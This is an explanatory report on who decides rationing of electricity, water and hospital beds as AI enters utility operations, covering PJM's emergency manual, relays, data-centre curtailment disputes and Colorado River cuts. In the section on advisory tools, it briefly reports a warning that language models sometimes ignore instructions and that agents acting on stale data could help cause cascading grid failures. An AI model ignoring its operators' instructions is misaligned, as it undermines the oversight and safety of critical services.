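# Who should decide rationing when an AI operates scarce public utilities

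## Shortages of power, water and hospital beds, and what AI does in them

Rationing in a public utility means deciding which users go without when there is not enough for everyone. Electricity grids, waterworks and hospitals all have procedures for it, and officials wrote most of them for human operators. AI now helps run all three services, which raises the question of which rationing choices the AI may make and which a person or public body should keep.

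Texas faced such a shortage in February 2021, when severe cold drove up demand for heating and froze power plants and gas wells. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki's December 2025 slide deck from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government energy laboratory, puts the winter peak at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one. In the early hours of 15 February, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, ordered load shedding, the deliberate cutting of some customers' electricity so that the whole grid does not fail. ERCOT later said the grid had been less than five minutes from collapse. It told local utilities how much demand to shed, and operators in the utilities' control rooms chose which circuits to cut and therefore which districts lost power. Millions of people lost their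 heating, some for days.

### The four decisions

Several people made separate decisions that night, and the utilities had made others years earlier, when they listed the circuits they meant to spare. This kind of rationing involves four decisions. First, someone sets the order of priority before any shortage, deciding who loses supply first and who last. This order is the rationing rule. Second, someone declares the emergency, which brings the rule into force. Third, someone applies the order by matching it to the actual circuits, customers or patients of the day and carrying it out. Fourth, someone must be able to depart from the rule when it does not fit, because no rule covers every case.

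| Decision | Electricity | Water | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the order | A utility exempts its critical loads, such as hospitals and gas compressors, from load shedding | A city's drought plan stops lawn watering before it touches indoor use | A health department writes crisis standards of care, the official rules for treating patients when a hospital cannot give everyone normal care |
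| Declaring the emergency | The grid operator announces its highest alert level as reserves run out | A water board declares the next drought stage when the reservoir falls below a set level | A state government activates the crisis standards |
| Applying the order | A control-room operator disconnects the next circuits on the list | The waterworks cuts deliveries to the users whom the plan puts first | A triage team, which sorts patients by who gets scarce care first, assigns the last intensive-care beds |
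| Departing from it | The operator skips a listed circuit because a warming shelter has just opened on it | An official exempts a dialysis clinic from a cut | A doctor overrides a score that misses something about the patient |

An AI system could take over one of these decisions without the others. Letting it apply a list that a regulator wrote in public is a much smaller step than letting it write the list, so nobody can usefully answer whether AI should ration power without knowing which decision is meant. The least clear boundary is between applying a rule and departing from it. If a rule spares hospitals, an operator who spares a dialysis clinic may be interpreting the rule or breaking it, and the same is true of an AI system.

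### Seconds, days and months

The time a person has to decide depends on the resource, and electricity allows the least. Generation must match consumption from moment to moment to keep the grid's frequency steady, at 60 cycles a second in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage, and the grid can collapse within seconds. In the worst moments, automatic relays therefore cut power to some customers without waiting for a person to decide. If operators see the shortage coming, they have minutes or hours, which is enough time to order rotating outages, in which areas take turns without power.

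A hospital typically fills over hours or days. Managers can postpone operations, move patients to other hospitals, open another ward and, usually, convene a triage committee before the last bed is taken. A reservoir usually empties over months, which leaves time for public hearings and even a new ordinance. But a burst main can empty part of a water network in an afternoon, and a train crash can fill an emergency department even faster.

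Speed is therefore a strong reason to give a machine authority over electricity, a weaker one for hospital beds and almost no reason in a drought. Even on the grid, it mainly justifies letting the machine apply priorities, since the utility can set them months before a shortage. A utility that forecasts severe cold a week ahead also has time to review its priority list, put an authorised person on call and agree a fallback rule for what the system does if that person does not answer in time.

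### Language models, optimisers and agents

Three kinds of software are common in these services. One is the language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and can act through software tools. It can summarise a procedure or explain an alarm in ordinary English, but its answers can be wrong even when they are fluent.

An optimiser searches for the settings that make one quantity, its objective function, as large or as small as possible within given limits. For example, the program that dispatches power plants searches for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a power line. Fairness between customers affects the result only if someone writes it into the objective or the limits.

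An AI agent pursues a goal over a series of steps and chooses its tools as it goes. Most current agents are built around a language model. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 engineering panel, defines agentic AI as using generative AI "to act independently toward a goal". Khuhro is an executive at the software vendor OATI. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can send commands to other systems.

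Regulators have begun to define AI broadly enough to cover all of these uses. In September 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the New York Public Service Commission defined an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet objectives that humans define. These three outputs carry very different amounts of authority in rationing, because a wrong prediction misleads an operator, while a wrong decision disconnects a street if the system can carry it out.

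### Software that advises

Prediction is the most established use of AI here. Utilities already use deep learning to forecast load and weather, according to Utility Dive. In one of its examples, Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is adopting a Google weather model that forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that an error of one degree can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a power shortfall in extreme weather could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. People still decide whether to declare an emergency, but those who rely on such a forecast will declare one early, late or not at all depending on what it shows.

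The next use of AI is to recommend actions to operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations" in critical moments. Part of the problem is the volume of alarms, which Kroposki puts at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, when a control room is flooded with them. NLR's answer is eGridGPT, an advisory tool that combines a language model with a digital twin, a running simulation of the real grid on which the software can test a step before anyone takes it. The laboratory aims to simulate 1,000 scenarios in half an hour.

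Advice from a companion tool for alarms can come close to being the decision itself. In Kroposki's worked example, an operator notices something odd and asks the assistant to check the alarms and run simulations. The assistant reports that measurements from several substations have stopped and offers to restart the data link. It also finds transmission lines overloading and offers to recalculate the power flows, then finds the frequency dropping and offers to adjust the generators. Each offer ends in a yes-or-no prompt. The assistant then forecasts that demand will rise within two hours, warns that a first-level energy emergency alert is possible, and brings up the procedure for one.

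The operator in this example makes every decision, including whether to declare an emergency. But the software has already sorted and interpreted the alarms and selected which page of the rulebook to open, and a person facing an alarm every few seconds has little chance to check any of that. Whoever holds the authority to declare an emergency needs a source of information about the grid other than the assistant, or they will have little real control over the decision.

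Agents are already in daily use for a related task, reviewing requests to take grid equipment out of service. The California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 such requests a day for generating equipment and another 200 for transmission equipment. Engineers call these "outages", though no customer loses power. Khuhro reports that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages, or three to four minutes a request. Each night, a group of agents now goes through the next day's 500 or more requests in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and compares them with past cases. One agent answers questions about procedures with citations, and another monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make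 the final decision. The figures come from the operator through the company that built the product, and they are better evidence that the system runs than that its recommendations are correct.

Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) warned the same panel that language models invent categories of grid data that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions, and that agents working from stale data could contribute to cascading failures. When asked how to test for an event that a model misses altogether, the panel recommended comparing the model with classical methods and keeping a human as the second line of defence. This is sensible, but it depends on the human still looking at the raw signals.

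Hospitals also use predictions to advise staff. Models estimate how many patients will come through the emergency department tomorrow, which inpatients are likely to go home and which are getting worse. Bed managers use these estimates to assign beds, plan staffing and decide when to open a ward. This isn't triage, but it gets close on a full ward, where a manager can use a list of patients ranked by likely discharge to decide whose bed to look at first. Waterworks use models to forecast demand and search pressure readings for leaks, and reservoir managers use them to weigh keeping water for the dry season against leaving room for a flood.

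### Software that acts

Machines have also acted on their own in these services for decades. Dispatch software sends power plants new instructions every few minutes without an operator approving each one. Controllers start and stop pumps according to the level in a tank, while optimisers shift pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap. Controlling equipment in this way sometimes determines which customers go without, although the people who run these systems do not think of them as choosing between customers. For example, when a controller lowers the pressure in a water network, the houses at the top of the hill lose water first, even if nobody decided that they should.

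Software for data centres comes closer to actual rationing. When a utility asks for a reduction in demand, Emerald AI's software, as described by Utility Dive, relays the request to participating data centres. It sets targets that each site can meet, coordinates cuts across computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators, and reports compliance. Under terms agreed beforehand, the utility defines the maximum size, minimum notice, frequency and duration of the cuts, and the data centre sets minimum levels for its critical work. "Utilities retain full dispatch authority," says Mansi Shah, the company's head of product.

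This is a fairly pure form of delegated authority, in which a lawful holder passes on some power to decide, within limits. The software helps apply an order but does not set one or declare the emergency. It is also an easy case, because everyone who loses power has agreed to it by contract, unlike the residents of a blacked-out district. In a shortage, the arrangement is useful because it makes cutting off people who have not agreed rarer. Boston University researchers, in modelling cited by Utility Dive, found that the workloads of AI data centres could flex by between 18% and 55% of their average power use and still meet their service requirements.

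Santee Cooper plans to go further in its own offices, using AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", though Wilson said that accountability and risk management would stay with human operators. The utility declined to say which processes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the plan extends beyond paperwork.

### Who holds the authority in late 2026

Formal guidance has for some time left decisions about the grid to human operators. In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada, published a white paper that treated AI in real-time operations as support for human operators, who remained responsible. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a set of slides from the team behind NLR's adviser, had put the same view more bluntly that May: "Final Decision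 Belongs to Operator, Not AI". Its diagram of control-room work runs from monitoring through recommendation to action and assigns decision-making to NERC-certified operators.

Two years later the tools are far more capable, and their uses in utilities have spread, though mostly to similar kinds of task. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) found AI supporting demand forecasts and maintenance priorities. Uneven outputs and utilities' inability to reconstruct what a system did held back wider use. An April survey of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities, summarised in T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments*, similarly found that the most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, catching faults early and managing outages.

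Utilities may keep people in charge because the software is unreliable, in which case the arrangement will last only until the software improves. Or they may do so because someone must be answerable for a public decision about who goes without, a reason that would remain however good the software became. Wilden's report points to the first reason more than the second, so current practice is weak evidence about who ought to decide.

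Government research money is also going into closing the gap in reliability. The US Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, had 297 projects in its first-year cohort by October 2026, only some of which concern the grid, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The most ambitious of these is a national AI platform for the operators of energy systems, which PNNL (2026) describes as a proposal to "support operators in real time". NLR leads it, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads and six more laboratories in support. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, also lists real-time support for operators among the tools that the programme funds, along with faster studies for connecting new users and plants.

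Much of the rest is planning. Brookhaven Lab has $14.2 million over three years for a model that simulates what happens when new loads join the grid, and ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes a scenario tool for infrastructure planners. AURORA-AI, a project led by the University of Alaska Fairbanks and listed in NLR's *Genesis Mission*, sounds closer to live operation because it aims at the "optimization" of Alaskan utilities with real-time AI. The July awards to NLR, which include work on predicting water resources, are first-phase grants to design and demonstrate research workflows (NLR, 2026), and none of them puts AI in control of valves or breakers.

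As of December 2026, there is no public record of an AI system choosing by itself which customers lose power, which district loses water or which patient goes without a bed. Relays cut customers off automatically, but they follow settings that engineers chose in advance. An AI system's decision could also have gone unrecorded, because nobody has a full list of the systems utilities run. When New York's regulators ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, they conceded that the extent of those uses "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported.

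Some of the people building these tools don't expect AI to stay limited to advising operators. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists "control and operations support" among the possible uses of large grid models. Kroposki's list of functions for the future control room includes both better recommendations for operators and "Automation especially in emergency condition".

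## Written rules for cutting electricity

Software that takes part in a grid emergency has to fit rules that human operators already follow. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia, and its *Manual 13: Emergency Operations* (PJM, 2026) contains some of the most detailed of these rules. The manual also serves as PJM's plan under EOP-011, NERC's standard for emergencies. PJM's member companies, including power-plant owners and local utilities, have agreed to obey its directives in an emergency.

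PJM's control-room dispatchers declare the emergency and have "absolute authority" to order load shedding. But dispatchers at the local utilities, who know what each circuit feeds, choose which customers lose power.

### The steps before load shedding

PJM issues four kinds of notice. An advisory usually comes three to five days ahead, and an alert comes a day or more ahead. Both give members time to postpone maintenance and get plants ready. On the day, a warning normally comes before an action, which members must carry out.

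PJM also issues NERC's energy emergency alerts, a three-level scale that grid operators use to tell one another how serious a shortage is. At level 1, the operator has committed all its available resources and is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it has started to reduce demand through public appeals, lower voltage or contracts that allow interruption. At level 3, it can no longer keep the minimum reserve against the sudden loss of a plant or line. PJM issues level 3 when it warns that load shedding may follow, so a level 3 alert can end without any household being disconnected.

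The first reductions come from customers who have sold PJM the right to cut them. PJM sends instructions to curtailment service providers, firms that recruit factories, shops and other users to reduce demand for payment. These users get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, and the reductions are mandatory and last at least an hour. PJM picks the area and the notice period, but the customers volunteered when they signed up. In the neighbouring Midcontinent grid, contracted resources that fall short face penalties, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) conditionally accepted revisions to those penalties in October 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's news service.

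PJM then runs power plants above their normal economic maximum, buys emergency power and recalls exports. If recalling exports would push a neighbouring grid into load shedding, PJM tries to recall less, unless it needs the power to avoid shedding load itself. This is a rationing rule between regions, and it puts PJM's customers first. Utilities also switch off unneeded lights and equipment in their own offices.

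Voltage reduction is the last measure that leaves everyone connected. PJM orders utilities to lower the voltage on their local networks by 5%, which makes some equipment draw less power. Nobody has to choose between customers, because everyone on the affected lines shares the reduction. But it doesn't save much. In recent tests, PJM measured a 0.7% drop in demand, which would be about 700 megawatts on a day when demand is 100,000 megawatts.

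PJM describes this sequence only as the most probable one. Its dispatchers may take the steps "in whatever order is required to ensure overall system reliability", and may end them in a different order. This gives the people on shift broad power to depart from the written procedure.

Some departures need permission from outside the grid. The owner of a plant that has reached a pollution limit may need to obtain a temporary variance from an environmental regulator. The US Energy Department can also order plants to run under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, and it issued such emergency orders for PJM in 2026. PJM may ask for one before it sheds load, and its June 2026 revision of the manual added a procedure for using customers' backup generators. *Curtailment Priority Overview* (Pilong, 2026), a set of slides from April, placed these resources after voltage reduction and immediately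 before load shedding.

The orders do not settle who pays. The Troutman Energy Report noted that on 19 October FERC again rejected a proposal by the power company TransAlta to recover the cost of keeping a plant in Washington state available under a similar order, though TransAlta may file again.

### The order to cut

PJM calls ordered load shedding a "manual load dump". It is the tenth and last step, used when supply cannot meet demand or when nothing else will relieve a dangerously overloaded line. The dispatcher first checks that the grid has not split into separate pieces and that shedding load would help, since cutting demand in the wrong place can worsen the problem.

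Software then divides the cut between PJM's control zones. It compares demand with available supply in each zone to calculate any shortage. The operating agreement forbids PJM from cutting customers in one zone solely to cover another zone's lack of capacity. If every zone is short, each sheds load in proportion to its shortage. For example, if one zone is short by 600 megawatts and another by 300, and PJM needs to shed 450, the first sheds 300 and the second 150.

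PJM's dispatcher passes these amounts to the utilities, whose dispatchers must disconnect at least that much within five minutes. They report how much they have cut and keep the power off until PJM cancels the order.

Software already helps apply the order, and PJM suggests that utilities consider automated programs to meet the five-minute limit. A program that works down a utility's list would go only modestly beyond current practice, but it would give human dispatchers fewer chances to notice that the list is out of date.

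PJM's rules let it freeze changes to its software and data during an emergency, which would rule out switching an AI system to a new model version partway through a shortage. PJM also keeps operator logs and voice recordings as evidence of what its staff did, and retains its logged data for at least six years. An AI agent that issued instructions would need to leave a record of similar quality.

### Relays that cut without an order

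Five minutes is too slow for the worst failures. Automatic relays in substations handle those through under-frequency load shedding. Each relay measures the frequency on its line and opens a circuit breaker if the frequency stays below a set value for a fraction of a second. Engineers set different values for different circuits, so a small drop disconnects one block of customers and a deeper drop disconnects the next. If disconnecting the first block restores the balance between supply and demand, the frequency recovers and the remaining breakers stay closed.

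NERC's standard for these schemes, PRC-006, specifies the result they must achieve but leaves others to choose which customers lose power. Across most of North America, a scheme must handle a generation shortfall of up to 25% of demand. It must keep the frequency from falling below 58 hertz (cycles a second) and bring it back to 59.3 within a minute. Power plants start to disconnect at 57.5 hertz, according to PJM, so its dispatchers must use every remaining procedure, including manual load dump, if the relays have operated and the frequency is still falling.

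Great Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and its Grid Code specifies how much demand relays must disconnect as the frequency falls. In England and Wales, relays disconnect the first 5% of demand at 48.8 hertz and a total of 60% by 47.8 hertz.

Engineers decide beforehand which circuits go in which block, and relays cut the blocks when the frequency falls to a set threshold, without anyone declaring an emergency. Nobody can change the plan as it is being carried out, so if a shelter has opened on a circuit in the first block, the relay still cuts its power.

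These relays are the best precedent for giving a machine authority to cut people off, but the precedent is narrow. An engineer can predict exactly what a relay will do from its settings, and a regulator can check those settings months before a shortage. An AI system that chose circuits according to the day's conditions would have discretion that no relay has. The need for speed does not justify that discretion, because the relays can already disconnect preset blocks within seconds.

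### Critical loads and rotating outages

Every utility in PJM has to plan its cuts around critical loads. PJM lists hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centres, wastewater plants, telecommunications, the power supplies of generating stations and substations, and the gas facilities that feed power plants. Some of these are listed because the grid itself depends on them. Cutting power to a gas compressor, for example, can reduce a power plant's fuel supply and deepen the shortage, as happened in Texas in February 2021.

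The more specific provisions protect the grid. Utilities must minimise the overlap between the circuits they plan to cut and those serving loads essential to the grid's reliability, and must identify and prioritise critical gas facilities. PJM also gives high priority to the loads it needs to restart the grid after a total collapse. PJM does not rank hospitals against wastewater plants. Its list does not mention nursing homes or dialysis clinics, but it introduces the health and safety examples with "such as", so utilities can add them.

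Breakers cut power by circuit, and a circuit usually serves a whole neighbourhood. A household that shares a circuit with a hospital therefore keeps its power when an identical household two streets away loses it, even though no official decided that the first household deserved it.

PJM also asks utilities to rotate the outages "when feasible" and to consider limiting the total number of customers affected. These instructions can conflict. Rotating an outage through 40,000 homes spares each of them a long spell without heating, but it affects four times as many customers as leaving the same 10,000 homes dark all night. In freezing weather, most people would probably prefer rotation, because an unheated house becomes more dangerous the longer the outage lasts. PJM leaves the balance to the utility, so a programmer who gave an optimiser either instruction as its objective function would be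 deciding something the rule leaves open.

Rotation also depends on having enough circuits to rotate. PJM tells utilities to keep circuits with under-frequency relays out of ordered cuts as far as possible, because a relay cannot shed a circuit that is already off. If a utility has to cut these circuits, it should start with those whose relays are set to the lowest frequency, which would be the last to operate.

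Suppose a utility serves 1,000 megawatts of demand, with 300 on circuits with critical loads and another 250 on circuits with relays. That leaves 450 megawatts to rotate. If PJM orders a cut of 150 megawatts, the utility can form three groups and keep each one off for a third of the time. If PJM orders a cut of 400, almost the whole pool has to stay off, which leaves little room to rotate when people need it most. Each addition to the critical-load list shrinks the pool, so a smaller cut causes the same problem.

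### Great Britain's published rota

Great Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code covers shortages lasting days or weeks. Ministers bring it into force using emergency powers. The National Energy System Operator, a public body that balances the grid, then works out how much demand to cut, and the regional network companies switch customers off on a rota.

The code divides customers into 18 blocks, each with a letter, and the day into eight periods of three hours. If one block were off at a time around the clock, each would lose power about three times a week. In a deeper shortage, more blocks are cut off at the same time. Households can look up their letter to see when they would lose power.

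A site that wants protection has to apply before any shortage, and it qualifies only if the network company can keep its supply on while cutting off its neighbours. This means fewer customers keep their power just because they share a circuit with a hospital. People who depend on medical equipment at home get no exemption, and rely on a register that network companies use to warn and help them.

Under Britain's Grid Code, the system operator responds to a sudden shortage by telling the network companies how much to cut. The companies then choose which circuits to cut, much as in PJM.

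| Rule | Who sets the order | Who declares the emergency | Who applies the order | Who may depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's ordered cuts | PJM divides the cut between zones, and utilities list the circuits | PJM's dispatchers | PJM's software calculates the shares, and utility dispatchers disconnect circuits | PJM's dispatchers can reorder the steps; the choice of circuits is up to each utility's plan |
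| Under-frequency relays | Utility engineers, within NERC's standard | Nobody; a frequency threshold triggers the cut | The relay | Nobody in the moment |
| Great Britain's rota | The government writes the code, and network companies assign the blocks | Ministers | The system operator sets the level, and network companies switch the blocks | Ministers, by giving new directions |

The British rota needs very little judgement on the day, so it would be easy to automate and would gain little from an AI system with discretion. PJM's arrangement leaves more judgement to the utility dispatcher, who has five minutes to find out whether a listed circuit now feeds a warming shelter. Software with live records of shelters and clinics could help the dispatcher a great deal. But the utility's own plan gives the dispatcher the freedom to skip a circuit, so a utility that installed such software would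 have to decide whether the software may skip circuits itself or only propose skipping them to the dispatcher.

### Whether data centres go first

Critical-load lists name the customers who should keep their power. Since 2025, American legislators and grid operators have argued about whether large new data centres should be cut off first.

In Texas, Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect after the end of that year. They must have equipment that lets their utility curtail them when ERCOT orders load shedding, with exceptions for critical industrial and gas facilities. The legislature decided which customers must be ready for a cut, but ERCOT still declares the emergency and the utility still carries out the cut. Being able to disconnect a data centre does not mean the utility must disconnect it before anyone else, and much depends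 on the detailed rules. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has taken these up in Docket 59220, in which it issued an order in July 2026, and in a proposed rule, 25.521.

In PJM, the argument began with the terms for connecting large users. In March 2026 FERC denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which sought to establish that PJM could turn away large loads it could not reliably serve. FERC said it was considering the issues in other proceedings, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. Pennsylvania's governor opposed "rationing" connections. Refusing a connection is a form of rationing done years before any shortage, and it means the operator does not have to cut that customer's power later.

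One of those proceedings did produce a rule that puts some data centres among the first to be cut. In a June order on loads built beside power plants, FERC (2026) required PJM to offer them network integration service, including a new interim service without guaranteed supply for customers still waiting for grid upgrades. According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, customers on the interim service agree to cut their demand before an emergency begins, and in return they can connect before the upgrades are complete.

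PJM's operations staff had already sketched the order in which such customers would be cut. Pilong put exports without guaranteed transmission first, followed by co-located loads on a non-firm contract, those on the interim service, and users that connect under a proposed "connect and manage" programme. This new group would be cut before the customers PJM pays to reduce demand, and well before ordinary households.

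In a separate order of 18 June, FERC (2026) addressed large loads more generally. It described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving them while keeping the grid reliable and affordable.

In August PJM proposed to go further. Its Interim Resource Adequacy Service would have applied to new large loads that neither brought their own generating capacity nor were covered by a special capacity purchase, which PJM planned in order to fill shortfalls from June 2027. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* gave the threshold as 50 megawatts. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, PJM would use a new emergency procedure in a shortage to tell utilities to reduce or transfer the new large loads' demand before it took any step that would cut off traditional consumers, including households. PJM would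 also keep a registry of large loads so that states and utilities could apply the service to them "if they choose".

The case for this plan is that a data centre that arrives without new supply makes a shortage more likely, and its owner, unlike a household, can choose to add generation. Some data centres can also shift work elsewhere or run on their own generators. The main argument against the plan is that it treats similar users unequally. During a shortage, each megawatt used by a data centre from 2024 strains the grid as much as one used by a data centre from 2027, but the plan would cut only the newer one. Cutting a new data centre first can also do harm, because a hospital's records may run there.

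FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. According to the Troutman Energy Report, it accepted the definition of a large load and the registry but refused the interim service and the related rules on bringing new capacity. It refused these proposals because they either appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction or had not been shown to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result in a separate statement. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, likewise reported that the plan intruded on the authority of the states.

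FERC regulates interstate transmission, and customers who take the interim transmission service accept earlier cuts as one of its terms. The August plan would instead have ranked a utility's retail customers against one another, and states normally regulate retail supply. This probably explains much of the difference in outcome, though the finding on discrimination suggests that a clearer claim to jurisdiction would not have been enough.

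FERC's decision mostly concerns who may require data centres to lose power first, rather than whether they should. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reported that the decision left the issue largely to the states. PJM covers more than a dozen jurisdictions, which could adopt different rules. A data centre in Virginia might lose power before the households around it while an identical one in Ohio stayed on, even if both utilities were cutting power because of the same regional shortage.

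The later filings have moved towards planning. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules on bringing capacity and transparent costs. On 21 October NERC asked FERC for permission to register the owners and operators of "computational loads", which would bring data centres directly under its compliance system. NERC was concerned about their electrical behaviour, and registration would not decide their place in the order of cuts.

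PJM therefore has approval for a registry of large loads but no region-wide rule for cutting them first. Utilities could load that registry into their load-shedding software long before any state rules on which customers to cut first. Whoever configured the software to cut the registered loads first, or to ignore the registry, would then be making that decision, though no one had given them the authority to make it.

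## Written rules for water shortages and overfull hospitals

A water supplier in California normally has to hold a public hearing before declaring an emergency, because a drought leaves time for one, whereas PJM's dispatchers can declare a power emergency in minutes.

### Staged plans in California

The supplier's governing body, usually an elected board or a city council if the supplier is public, declares the emergency. Public.Law's *Water Code section 350* requires it to do so when it finds that ordinary demand would leave too little water for drinking, sanitation and firefighting. Its discretion therefore lies in how it interprets the forecasts.

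According to a law firm's guide, Hanson Bridgett's *Procedural Requirements for Declaring Water Shortage Emergency and Adopting Water Use Restrictions* (2014), a water supplier must hold a hearing before declaring a shortage emergency and publish notice of it at least seven days ahead. At the hearing, customers can protest against the declaration or explain what they need. The code doesn't require a hearing if a broken dam, pump or pipe causes an immediate emergency.

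State law also sets the top priorities. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Water Code*, after declaring an emergency the governing body must adopt restrictions that save water "for the greatest public benefit", giving special weight to domestic use, firefighting and sanitation. It may then rank other purposes, but section 354, also on FindLaw, forbids it to discriminate between consumers who use water for the same purpose. A board could therefore cut golf courses before factories, but it could not cut one factory before another that used water for the same purpose. PJM's rejected plan to cut newer data centres first would be hard to reconcile with a rule like this.

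Larger urban suppliers must also keep a contingency plan with six standard levels. The *Draft 2025 Water Shortage Contingency Plan* of the Irvine Ranch Water District in Orange County quotes them from the code: shortages of up to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and more than 50%. Each supplier chooses the local measurements that define each level, such as the height of a reservoir, and the restrictions that apply. Early levels typically limit lawn watering to certain days, while later ones ban outdoor watering or give each household an allowance. Suppliers ask for small savings early in the hope of avoiding a shut-off like the one Cape Town planned for in 2018.

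Who declares a shortage level depends on how severe it is. In some districts the general manager can announce the mildest level. The board decides on deeper cuts. Under Vista Irrigation District's *Water Supply Response Program Level 4*, for example, the directors declare a Level 4 shortage, typically one of up to 40%. If the governor proclaims a statewide drought emergency, the legislature intends the state water board to defer to these local plans as far as practicable, according to section 10632.3 on FindLaw. Most local plans also let customers apply for an exemption on grounds of health or hardship, so someone outside the control room can depart from the rule.

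Suppliers could use an AI forecast under this system without taking any authority from the board. The code already requires urban suppliers to write down the data and method they use to assess their supply each year, so a supplier that switched to a new forecasting model would have to record the change. The board would still need to know how often the model had been wrong, because it would declare an unnecessary emergency if it relied on a forecast that was too pessimistic.

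### Seniority on the Colorado River

California's boards rank uses of water, but on the Colorado River the law mostly ranks users by the date of their rights. Under the western doctrine of prior appropriation, whoever first put the water to use receives a full share in a shortage before later users receive anything. An alfalfa farm with a right from 1901 can therefore outrank a Phoenix hospital that depends on a canal Congress authorised in 1968.

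Users of the Colorado River hold rights to more water than it carries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026), the states that negotiated the 1922 compact assumed an average flow of 16.4 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons), but the flow since 2000 has averaged about 12.4 million. The compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin states and the same to the Lower Basin, and Congress later divided the Lower Basin's share among California, Arizona and Nevada.

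In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of the Interior may decide how to divide a shortage of Colorado River water among Arizona, California and Nevada, within limits set by statute. One limit is that the Secretary must satisfy the oldest rights first, in order of date. In 1968, Congress added that California's 4.4 million acre-feet would come before the supply of the Central Arizona Project, the canal that serves Phoenix and Tucson, in a shortage. Arizona had to accept this condition to get the canal authorised.

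Guidelines adopted in 2007 made declaring a shortage almost automatic. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, projected the level of Lake Mead for the following January. If the projection was at or below 1,075 feet above sea level, Arizona and Nevada took a fixed cut, and the cuts deepened at 1,050 and 1,025 feet. Later agreements added further cuts. AP's *Arizona, Nevada and Mexico will again get less Colorado River water* reported that in 2026 Arizona would lose 18% of its allocation, Nevada 7% and Mexico 5%. California would lose nothing because its water rights are senior.

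Those guidelines expire at the end of 2026. The seven basin states negotiated for years without agreeing on a replacement, even after Interior Secretary Doug Burgum convened their governors several times. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the federal government issued its own replacement on 21 August 2026. It lasts until 2036 and allows cuts to the three Lower Basin states of up to 3 million acre-feet a year. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) leaves the amounts to shorter-term guidelines, which normally last two years. It divides shortages according to existing law unless the holders of water rights agree otherwise.

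The first set of these rules, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), cuts the three states' supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. The Supreme Court had mentioned one simple method, dividing a shortage in proportion to each state's normal share. The table compares that method with the split in the guidelines.

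| State | Normal share (acre-feet) | Cut if proportional | Cut in the guidelines | Guideline cut as part of normal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 467,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 733,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 17% |

Under strict seniority, California would lose nothing while the Central Arizona Project still had water to give up. The guidelines fall between the two methods, and no formula produced them. They largely mirror a plan the three states proposed, according to Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026). The Secretary formally made the decision, but the states that would lose the water had worked out most of the split. The guidelines also create a federal pool in Lake Mead that can replace up to a quarter of the water some Arizona tribes lose, once the government has met its obligations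 under tribal settlements.

This split takes effect only if the three states sign an agreement; otherwise, the Secretary divides the cut according to "applicable law". Edwards (2026) reported in *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* that the states were still finalising the agreement at the end of October. Nevada had meanwhile sued over the federal plan. Arizona's water department moved to join the suit in October, according to Casanova (2026) in *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*. The Central Arizona Project followed, arguing that the plan disregards the 1922 compact. By 6 November the federal government had asked for more time to respond, according to Klepp (2026) in *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*. The new operations had already begun in October.

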